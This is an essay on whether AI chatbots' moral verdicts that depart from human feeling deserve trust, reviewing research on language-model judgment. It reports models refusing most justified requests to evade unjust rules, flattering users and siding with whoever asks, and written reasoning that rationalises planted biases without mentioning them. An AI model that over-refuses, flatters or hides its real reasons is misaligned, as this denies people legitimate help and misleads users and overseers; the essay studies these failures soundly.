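If the teacher's error is 9 and the pupil differs from the teacher by 4, the pupil's error is at most 5. The pupil's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree, because the pupil is trained to match the teacher as closely as it can and differs only where it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

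The right answers must be among the patterns the system could learn. In the clerk's case, the model must already be able to represent what makes the act wrong, and must not be able to represent the raters' prejudice just as easily. The first requirement is plausible for a model trained on a lot of moral argument, but the second is much less plausible because the same training data contains a lot of prejudice.

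The results of Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can correct some careless moral labels, but only in the sense of bringing them closer to what a crowd would say.

### Principles that override reactions

Developers also write down how they want a system to behave. Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a written constitution, using a model in place of some human raters to compare answers against the constitution's principles. OpenAI publishes a specification for its models. This kind of training comes after the system has learned from ordinary text, and can lead it to verdicts far from what most people would feel.

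Sometimes disagreeing with the raters will be an improvement. If they don't care what the clerk did when the patient is a drug addict, a principle that privacy doesn't depend on why someone is in hospital would lead the system to a better verdict than theirs. But a principle can also be bad, or the system can apply it where it doesn't belong. Suppose the hospital forbids its staff to tell the patient's family what the clerk did, and a nurse asks a chatbot how to let them know. Many people who are indignant at the clerk would help her, but a chatbot that has learned to respect institutional rules may decline.

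Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how often this happens. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In most, there was a good reason to break the rule. The body that made it might have no authority, the rule might be unjust in itself or unfairly applied, or the person might have a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were control cases with sound rules. The rule-makers included governments, landlords, schools, employers and families. Checks run by a language model removed any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, and two human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200.

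The researchers sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families. The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases where there was good reason to break the rule. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent. A check flagged 57.4% of the cases as calling for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a lock, but the models still declined 59.6% of the rest, so dangerous knowledge doesn't seem to explain all the refusals.

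The models differed a great deal. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests to evade a bad rule. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade a good one. Claude and Gemini were best at telling good rules from bad ones, though neither came close to helping with only the requests to evade bad rules, and with all of those.

Pattison and colleagues also report that the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases where it didn't, and they conclude that the models often recognise the problem and refuse anyway. This is the weakest of their findings. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the responses, and it agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether a response had helped. But it judged more often than the reviewers did that a response had considered whether the rule deserved obedience. The true figure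 is therefore probably lower than 57.5%, and more of the refusals may have involved no thought about the rule.

In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar blames the refusals on the training that turns a language model into an assistant. He thinks that training models to obey rules about their own behaviour also leads them to enforce other people's rules on users. He attributes the GPT models' behaviour to OpenAI's specification. The differences between developers fit this explanation, but the study did not test any model before its assistant training, so it can't show that the training caused the refusals.

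The study also did not ask people how they would respond to the requests, and many people who despise a rule would still hesitate to help a stranger break it. Lazar would like to know how many of the requests would get a helpful answer on an online forum, where people have long traded advice about landlords and employers. The refusals differ from what a reasonable person would presumably think of the rules, but until somebody finds out, we can only say that they probably differ from how people would respond to the requests.

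### Pressure to please

When the rater is also the user, as when the clerk picks the more forgiving reply, the system learns from someone with a stake in the verdict. Even a mild preference among users for forgiving replies could have a large effect.

Suppose that 60% of users prefer the reply that takes their side when two replies are otherwise equally good. In the formula that turns choices into scores, this gives the flattering reply an advantage of about 0.41. Developers commonly train a chatbot to raise its score while penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot gave the two replies equally often to begin with, the best compromise is

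odds of flattering = exp(0.41 / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot flatters 60% of the time, just as users would choose. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it flatters 98% of the time. The training has turned a mild majority preference into a nearly invariable habit, and the 40% of users who wanted candour almost never get it.

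The example exaggerates, because real rewards contain other terms that discourage flattery, but something like it does happen. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

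In work from 2025 and 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. When given r/AmItheAsshole posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster about half the time. In a related study, the researchers presented the same conflict from each side in turn, and in about half of the cases models told both parties that they had done nothing wrong.

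Their experiments with people suggest why flattery is hard to get rid of. Participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who trains a model on such ratings would tend to reward flattery.

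In this kind of disagreement, the system still follows human reactions, but it follows those of the person asking instead of those of onlookers. The person asking may sometimes be right and the onlookers wrong. But if the system would have sided with that person whether or not they were right, its support is no evidence that they were.

### Error

Some departures from human judgment have no basis in anybody's reactions, and others exaggerate a human failing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report both in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of four studies, they gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and others set costs and benefits against a moral rule.

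People often prefer doing nothing to doing something when either choice could cause harm, which psychologists call omission bias. This bias was stronger in the models. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A nurse who asked such a model "Should I tell the family?" might be told no, and she might get the same answer if she asked "Should I keep it from the family?"

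Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 with this training showed them, but the version with only pretraining did not. The news site 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI". The omission bias may arise in the same way as flattery. If raters slightly prefer cautious advice, training could turn this into a strong preference for inaction. This doesn't explain the bias towards "no", since people don't seem to have had that bias.

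Some apparent disagreements between models and people, and some apparent agreements, may result from how researchers present the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that models changed their answers to moral dilemmas when the researchers replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". It concludes that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people do not hold up, because the presentation of the options had distorted them.

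#### Distractions

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, emotionally coloured passages in front of moral questions, describing, for example, a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They chose passages irrelevant to the question and left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their usual duties. Some psychologists have claimed that such things influence people too, for instance that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes them more helpful, but others dispute the experiments.

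In one test the models chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages made them less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. In cases where the right choice was clear, an unpleasant passage lowered that probability for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, by more than 30% on average compared with no passage. The researchers' summary reports this figure, but every kind of passage lowered this model's score, including the cheerful ones. Compared with a neutral passage, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by little more than 10% at most, so much of the effect came from the extra text rather than its mood.

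Unpleasant passages generally made the models more disapproving when they judged other people's conduct, though GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on these questions. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. After one passage mentioned a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, Qwen3-4B considered in its written reasoning whether this might have put the user in a bad mood. It was predicting what the user would probably do instead of working out what the user should do.

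This explains how a system could go wrong by being good at prediction. People in a bad mood do behave worse, and stories about them reflect this. A system that learned from those stories may carry the pattern into its own choices. Lazar's group used some of the same distractions and found that capable models still picked out the morally relevant features of a case. The two results are compatible, because a model can identify everything that matters in a case while something else still affects its answer.

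#### Values that don't fit together

The experiment with seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, also came from Lazar's group (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026, *Incoherent Values?*). The model chose 20 times between each version and the same unrelated statement, and the researchers recorded how often the version won. A set of versions fails the test if a better version wins less often than a worse one. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but the set would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48, because the fourth is 0.50.

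With 30 unrelated statements, each model produced 3,000 such sequences, and its score is the share that never fall. (Lazar's essay describes the score as the share of failures, which would reverse the ranking.) GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% after pretraining alone. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and the average was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, but they did not consistently keep to that order in other comparisons.

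A model can get most steps right and still score low on this test, because a single dip fails a whole six-step sequence. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would pass only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of its sequences, which is what GPT-5.4 Mini scored with reasoning on. GLM-4.5's 10.1% is also hard to compare with the other scores, because the researchers calculated its win rates from the model's probabilities instead of from 20 choices, so even a tiny dip could count against it.

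The test is also too lenient, because a sequence that never changes passes. A model can therefore score well by ignoring how good each version is. Claude Opus 4.6 had the flattest win rates of any model. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its sequences showed a statistically detectable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. It had also written the seven versions of each statement, which may have helped its score too.

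Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom because the people who wrote their training text disagree about these topics. The pattern is uncertain, since there was only one statement about religion and three about personal freedom. Disagreement alone also wouldn't explain it. If a model simply reproduces the choices of a fixed mixture of coherent people, its win rate can never fall, because each person, and therefore the mixture, is at least as likely to choose a better version as a worse one. Disagreement would produce dips only if small changes of wording altered which people's choices the model reproduced. The model would then have values that nobody in its training data held, and this would be its own error.

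The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. *TrolleyBench* did compare models with people. It challenged four models with contradictory follow-up questions about moral dilemmas and reported only middling consistency. Lazar concedes that people are rarely coherent either, but points out that other people and institutions hold them to account.

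### Which departures promise improvement?

A single verdict can have several of these causes at once. If a chatbot rates the clerk's act 9 when the crowd's average is 6, the difference might come from a principle about privacy, an accident of wording, or the fact that the patient's daughter was asking, and the rating alone isn't enough to tell which.

| Cause of departure | Whom the system departs from | Is there reason to expect an improvement on human reactions? |
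|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Individuals, but hardly ever the crowd | Yes, where people's mistakes are independent, but not where they share them |
| Generalising beyond flawed labels | Raters whose labels don't fit the pattern it learned | Yes, if the right answers are easier to learn than the raters' mistakes |
| Written principles and later training | Potentially everyone | Only if the principles are sound and the system applies them where they belong |
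| Pressure to please | Onlookers, in favour of whoever is asking | No |
| Error | Anyone | No, though a mistaken process can hit on a better verdict by luck |

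## When a system disagrees with human feeling, what is its verdict worth?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about the clerk, and it replies that the clerk did nothing wrong, because the patient never found out and the reading cheered up some tired staff. Nearly everyone else who has heard the story is indignant. The reply alone won't show whether it comes from flattery, a mistake or a sound principle.

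### What would make the verdict true

If wrongness consists in people's actual reactions, a chatbot's verdict is false when it contradicts everyone's settled indignation. It could be right only about people whose indignation isn't settled, such as those who were furious over a weekend but would stop being angry if they looked at the facts more calmly. But if the chatbot talked to millions of people and persuaded enough of them, its verdict would become true.

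If wrongness is a matter of how informed and impartial people would react, the system's verdict is a prediction of those reactions, and it could be right even if everyone now disagrees with it. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known description of such a person, whom he called the ideal observer. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines how things are for everyone involved, has no stake in the matter, feels no personal love or hatred towards anyone in it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

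A chatbot has some evidence for predictions of this kind, because its training text includes many examples of people changing their minds as they learn more or calm down. Suppose that, across many stories, people's ratings of wrongness on the 0-to-10 scale fall by 1 point when they learn that the victim never found out, and by another half point when they don't know anyone involved. If the clerk's average rating is 9, this pattern suggests that an ideal observer would give about 7.5. The training text therefore supports a modest departure from the average much better than a rating of 0, which would go far beyond any correction that people in the text have made.

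On Firth's account, an act is wrong because of how an ideal observer would react to it. A chatbot may resemble that observer because it has read a great deal and has no personal stake in the case, but if it feels nothing, it has no reaction of its own and can only predict the observer's. If two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, because normal people differ, there would be no single reaction to predict.

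If wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, the chatbot's verdict could be right, but its training gives little reason to think so, because it was mostly rewarded for matching what people wrote and chose. How much its disagreement is worth then depends on how often it disagrees when people are right and how often when they are mistaken. Suppose that, of 1,000 acts that make nearly everyone indignant, 900 are wrong and 100 are not. If the chatbot labels 5% of the wrong acts and 30% of the others "not wrong", it disagrees with people about 45 + 30 = 75 acts and is right about 30 of them, or 40%.

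The acquittal therefore raises the probability that the clerk did nothing wrong from 10% to 40%. That is a large change, but the crowd is still more likely to be right than the system. If the system acquitted wrong and innocent acts equally often, the probability would stay at 10%. The size of the change depends on how often the system acquits wrong acts (5%) and innocent ones (30%), and someone would need to know the system's record to find those rates.

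### The missing record

Sarah McGrath, whose puzzle about moral testimony appeared earlier, thinks such records are very hard to come by in ethics. She published the puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) and explained the difficulty about records in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside, and a customer who knows nothing about making shoes can tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and last. An operation or a recovery often shows whether a doctor was right. But someone who wonders whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is a more reliable judge of right and wrong than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, has only her own moral judgment to go by, and that isn't an independent check.

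Pierson and Gibert add that this makes it hard for people who need a moral expert to choose one. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who is good at navigating, but someone with terrible moral judgment will choose experts who share her mistakes. For the same reason, a user who laughed at the letters would probably think well of the chatbot that acquitted the clerk.

A system's credentials don't settle how much its verdict is worth. Singer proposes that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories, are well informed about the facts, and have time to reflect. A current chatbot arguably meets most of these criteria. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates meet them too, and that the professors who meet them to the highest degree disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so many of them must be wrong.

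Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues for the stricter requirement that moral experts know the correct or best moral theory and use it when they advise others. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, an expert must be a utilitarian and support her advice by appealing to utilitarianism. This would give users something definite to look for in a chatbot, but only if they already knew which theory was correct, and they can't check theories any more independently than they can check experts.

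McGrath doesn't think the problem is hopeless. She sees it as a difference of degree between ethics and other subjects. If moral philosophers had a breakthrough and came to agree, people might reasonably conclude that they could identify the experts. Injustice also tends to have visible effects, such as unrest, so moral beliefs get some feedback from the world. That feedback would help more with an unjust tax than with the clerk, whose victim died without knowing there was anything to protest.

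Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women, and McGrath accepts that a run of early successes counts in favour of the tradition they shared. A system could also build up such a record if people kept its dissenting verdicts and reviewed them decades later. But McGrath doubts that anyone can identify reformers in advance by their traits, because moral reform happens in many ways. Bentham applied an abstract principle to a neglected group, while attitudes to same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s largely because well-liked public figures came out.

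Ordinary observation can also count for or against a moral belief. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, describes her argument for this. You might believe that a kind of behaviour is seriously wrong, and that a certain person would never regularly do anything seriously wrong. If you then discover that this person regularly behaves that way, you might reasonably become less sure that the behaviour is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive, but points out that the evidence bears on the moral question only through the assumption that the person is decent.

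McGrath notes that the same reasoning counts against reformers. When a practice is wrong but hardly anyone has noticed, many decent people take part in it, and their participation is evidence that it is acceptable. That kind of evidence would also count against a system that condemned something most decent people do. In the clerk's case, the evidence against the chatbot is decent people's indignation.

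### Reasons that people can judge for themselves

A user who can assess the chatbot's reasons doesn't need its track record. Its reason for excusing the clerk was that the patient never found out. She can ask whether that would also excuse a nurse who secretly reads patients' diaries, or a husband whose affair is never discovered. If she decides that people can be wronged without knowing it, the verdict loses its support. If the reason had instead been that the patient asked for the letters to be read out, she could check that with the ward.

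Examining a chatbot's stated reasons is the most useful check available, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with its verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted biases that influenced models' answers. The models' written reasoning rationalised those answers without mentioning the biases. Lanham and colleagues found in the same year that as models became more capable, their written reasoning became a less faithful guide to how they reached their answers. Both studies used models that are now old, and it matters a good deal whether the trend has continued. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's moral verdicts were based on the justifications it gave.

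A good argument for acquitting the clerk is still useful to the user even if it played no part in the chatbot's verdict, because she can assess it herself. But if the chatbot actually acquitted the clerk because the story sounded light-hearted, its stated concern for whether anyone suffers won't help her predict what it will excuse in other cases.

A user may also find the reasons convincing only because she has seen one side. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and don't keep to a stable one. A chatbot asked to argue against the clerk is likely to do so as fluently as it argued for acquittal, so she learns little from its skill in defending its verdict. She learns more if she reads both cases and one holds up better against her objections.

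Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated moral advice from GPT-4o above an ethicist's. Like the choices people made in Kilov and colleagues' experiments, these ratings are evidence of good advice only if people can recognise good advice. Finding out whether they can raises McGrath's problem again.

High average ratings also don't show how good GPT-4o is when it contradicts nearly everyone. Advice that people rate highly probably tends to agree with what they already thought. To study disagreements, researchers would have to collect cases in which the system and the raters had already reached opposite verdicts, then see how the raters judged the system's reasons.

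### Stability when irrelevant details change

A verdict is worth little if it changes when someone rewords the story without changing what happened. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts with this kind of simple rewording. The models had scored better than people on ethics datasets, yet made basic moral errors that people rarely make. So a user who gets a surprising verdict on the clerk should at least ask again in different words.

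A consistently prejudiced system would still pass this test. McGrath makes a similar point about reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Someone who starts out convinced that people must occasionally kill at random could adjust everything else to fit and end up consistent. Phillips answers that coherence is better seen as a standard for a society's shared deliberation than for one person's beliefs, and that a society which reasons well from mistaken starting points is unlucky but not unjustified. That may be fair to the society, but it is less reassuring to someone using a system that learned from it.

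Consistency can also require a system to disagree with people. Snoswell and colleagues cite a result in the theory of collective choice, associated with List and Pettit, that combining the judgments of people who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose three of the clerk's colleagues agree that the clerk did wrong if and only if the letters were private and it is wrong to read out private letters without consent. They answer the questions as follows.

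| | Were the letters private? | Is it wrong to read out private letters without consent? | Did the clerk do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views contradict each other, even though each colleague's views are consistent. A system that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself too, so a consistent system must depart from the majority on at least one. It could condemn the clerk, deny that the letters were private, or allow people to read out private letters. Any of these would make it consistent, so consistency can't show which is right.

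### Agreement between systems

If several independent systems acquit the clerk, their agreement might make up for the missing record. In the earlier example, one acquittal multiplied the odds that the clerk was innocent by 0.30/0.05, or 6, raising them from 1:9 to 6:9. Two more acquittals from independent, equally reliable systems would multiply the odds by another 36, giving 24:1, a probability of 96%.

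Today's systems are far from independent. According to *Introducing talkie*, modern models differ in disposition and ability but are closely related, because they all learned from the web, directly or through text produced by other models. Companies also use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Three chatbots that learned to excuse the clerk from the same pages count only once, like people who repeat a single post, so the probability stays at 40%.

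The developers of Talkie, the model trained on old English-language text, hope that comparing models trained on different sources will show how much of a model's behaviour comes from the web. If a model trained without web text agreed with modern ones about the clerk, their agreement would be more informative, because it could not come from the habits of internet forums. But the models could still share an error that runs through most of what people have ever written. For most of history, few hospital patients too poor to pay could publish anything, so old and new text may both record more of what staff found funny than of what patients minded.

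### People who come round

McGrath suggests a way to build a track record without an answer key. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not you have come round to the friend's view after further thought, experience or discussion. It may then be reasonable to expect the friend to be right about the questions you still disagree on. A user could keep the same kind of record for a chatbot, and a developer could keep one across thousands of users.

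A chatbot can earn such a record by being persuasive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes conversations in which the model acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers and substance use. Users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing, accepted the model's description of their behaviour as virtuous or pathological, and often adopted its standards without independent moral reasoning. Some of these conversations lasted more than 200 exchanges. A month later, some users might well say that the model had been right, but that would be weak evidence that it was.

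One way to separate insight from persuasion would be to have the system argue for each verdict with a different group. Suppose 60 of 100 people who were indignant at the clerk change their minds after a week of hearing the defence. If the same system can talk 55 of 100 people out of the opposite view, it is simply good at changing minds. If it can persuade only 10, the defence has some advantage over the case against the clerk. Even then, people might find the defence easier to accept because it is comforting, since many of them have also read something they shouldn't have. It would help to give people the best objections too, and to let them think without the system before they answer.

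An unreasoned change of mind can still be an improvement. For example, many people changed their attitudes to same-sex couples because they liked someone, without working through an argument. So a verdict may still be true when someone endorses it because they were persuaded, but their endorsement is no longer evidence for it.

### Could a model reject what its own period accepted?

Researchers could test whether a system can improve on the feelings it learned from by training it only on text from a past period and seeing whether it rejects a practice that people of that time accepted but later generations came to condemn.

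Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, an early set of tools for studying how values change over time. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and made two models for each of the nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. They described each model's values by its answers to 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions. They then set other systems three tasks: keeping up with people's values as they changed from century to century, anticipating the values of later centuries, and influencing people without holding back the change.

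To anticipate later values, some systems learned only from each century's preferences, while others extrapolated from the changes between centuries. In a simplified version, if people rated the wrongness of reading out patients' letters at 2 in one century and 4 in the next, extrapolation would predict 6 for the third. With a training method that uses a reward model, the best extrapolating system scored 29.5, against 23.3 for the best system that did not extrapolate. With a method that learns directly from choices, the systems that did not extrapolate scored slightly better, 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

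ProgressGym can't show whether a model would reject what its period accepted. Its historical models started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and were then trained further on old text. A 16th-century model that condemned slavery might be drawing on the modern text. Yakura and colleagues point out that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, and further training probably doesn't either. Qiu and colleagues report that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They also measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, so if people became more cruel, a system that predicted the change would score well.

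A fairer test needs a model that has never seen later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1913. Turning such a model into a chatbot with modern example conversations could teach it modern attitudes, so Luo and colleagues limited the answers in their examples to vocabulary from historical documents. They also built a benchmark of 2,344 events to test what the model knows and whether anything from after its cutoff has leaked in. A group in Zurich has built Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the group hopes to reconstruct what people in the past believed.

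With models like these, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose a practice that most writers accepted before 1914 and most people now reject. Many doctors, for example, thought it right to hide a fatal diagnosis from the patient.
2. Search the training text for people who objected at the time, and train a second model without their writing.
3. Check that the models describe the practice as their period did when they are only asked what people thought of it.
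4. Ask whether the practice is right, and for what reasons, without hinting at the modern answer.
5. Do the same with practices that people accepted then and still accept.

The last step guards against a model that condemns practices indiscriminately. If it condemned 12 of 20 practices that people later rejected and 11 of 20 that they still accept, its judgments would be almost random. If the figures were 12 and 2, it would have anticipated much of later opinion. The model trained without the objectors matters because the other model might only be repeating a minority view from its training data. Mill's arguments for women's equality were in print long before 1913, and so were many bad arguments against accepted opinion.

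A model trained on the writing of a society that accepted slavery could come to condemn it by applying that society's own moral reasons. According to Phillips, McGrath observes that "slavery is unjust" would once have seemed obviously false to countless people who fully understood the claim. Phillips replies that it is much harder to argue this about more basic claims, such as that an action's causing pain is a reason not to do it. The model could therefore find many of the reasons for condemning slavery in what slave-owners wrote about people who were not enslaved, but it is unclear whether it would use them.

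Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that the developers of Talkie have proposed similar research in science. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Astronomers can check the answer with a telescope. In the moral version, researchers can check the answer only against later opinion, so a success would show that a system can move beyond the views of the people it learned from, towards those of their descendants. Most people will think the later views were usually better, but anyone who doubts this will learn little from the test.

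Some historical models, including the Polish ones in *Wieszcz-XIX*, only continue text, so researchers can't ask them what is right and have to compare the probabilities of different continuations. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes a series of models with a new cutoff every year from 1999 to 2024. Such a series could show whether the models' output began to favor same-sex marriage before most of the writers they learned from did.

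### Three proposals for moral advice

The clerk's acquittal would carry different weight under three proposals for using AI in moral judgment. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor modelled on Firth's ideal observer. The advisor would gather information and judge consistently and without self-interest, but it would apply the user's own principles, whereas Firth's observer is meant to give one answer for everyone. If a user who believes in privacy asked about the clerk, the advisor could justify an acquittal only by showing that it follows from her own principles. She could easily check a verdict that went against her feelings, since she knows what she believes or can find out. But the advisor could correct her reactions and never her principles. If another user wrongly believed that patients have no right to privacy, the advisor would only help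 them apply that belief more consistently.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues would start from many people's judgments and correct them. In their work on who should receive a donated kidney, people say which facts about patients ought to matter and then choose between pairs of patients. A model learns from the choices, and the researchers adjust it to predict what people would choose if they were better informed and less biased. The system is therefore meant to depart from people's actual choices. If many people favoured patients of their own race but agreed that race shouldn't matter, the corrected model's predictions would match their considered view. But somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Indignation at the clerk might come from respect for the dying or from squeamishness about death, and if they treated all of it as squeamishness, the corrected model would predict that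 people wouldn't blame the clerk.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, a system shouldn't have to match anyone's verdicts. It should instead meet the standard that people in a diverse society set for one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) likewise requires only that a system's outputs stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses.

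Researchers rarely test whether a system's verdicts are reasonable. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 10 did so, while 52 compared models with some reference standard and 28 measured consistency. Snoswell and colleagues call the question "still untouched" in their discussion, which doesn't fit their count of 10 very well.

If nearly everyone is indignant at the chatbot's acquittal, the verdict probably lies outside the range this standard accepts, even if its reasons are good and perfectly consistent. That seems right for a system that gives advice to the public. But the range depends on what reasonable people now think, so an 18th-century system that condemned slavery might have fallen outside it. Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge that their aim is social cooperation among people who have no access to moral truth. A system that met their standard would cooperate well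 with people, but its judgment would probably be no better than theirs on matters where everyone is wrong.

### Looking again and deferring

An acquittal that raises the probability of innocence from 10% to 40% is a good reason to reconsider the clerk's case, but there is still a 60% chance that the clerk did something wrong. Someone who deferred to the chatbot whenever it disagreed with nearly everyone would be wrong more often than right, though ignoring it would mean missing the 30 innocent people among the 75 it acquits.

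*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a general policy of this kind, which it calls a total evidence account. Users should add an AI system's output to their other evidence, whereas some philosophers think an authority's verdict should replace that evidence. This suits the clerk's case well. The user can weigh the acquittal together with other people's indignation, her own reaction and whatever she thinks of the chatbot's reasons. But she has to count each consideration only once. If the point that the patient never found out has already persuaded her, the fact that the chatbot made it gives her little further reason to agree with the chatbot.

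*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests when more deference might make sense. It argues that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself, which looks suspicious in other subjects too. The suspicion disappears when the other person really is better placed. In one example, a teacher is grading a student who has disrupted his class all term. He knows he should grade the paper on its merits and worries that he will be too harsh, so he asks a colleague and gives the grade she suggests. McGrath cites Montaigne's advice that people in a quarrel should stop a passing stranger.

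A chatbot can be that stranger for a user who is angry, exhausted or personally involved, provided that it doesn't side with whoever is asking. The clerk's manager, who is also the clerk's friend and has to decide on a penalty, could sensibly give a good deal of weight to a system's verdict on a neutral account of the facts. The system would then be correcting for her friendship, and most onlookers would agree with it. Its acquittal of the clerk is different because it contradicts people who have no stake in the case and know as much about it as the system does.

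What the user should do also depends on whether the system's verdict is stricter or more lenient than human feeling. Suppose nobody minds the porter's ringtone of a snoring patient, but the chatbot's verdict is that it's wrong. Even if the porter thinks there is only a 40% chance that the verdict is right, he can delete the recording and lose only a joke. If the chatbot's verdict is that the clerk did nothing wrong, acting on it means letting staff go on reading patients' letters aloud. With the same 40% chance that the verdict is right, there is a 60% chance of wronging the dying, which is a lot to risk for some amusement at work. So people can reasonably act on a system's dissent before they believe it, and more readily when it calls for more care than when it calls for less.
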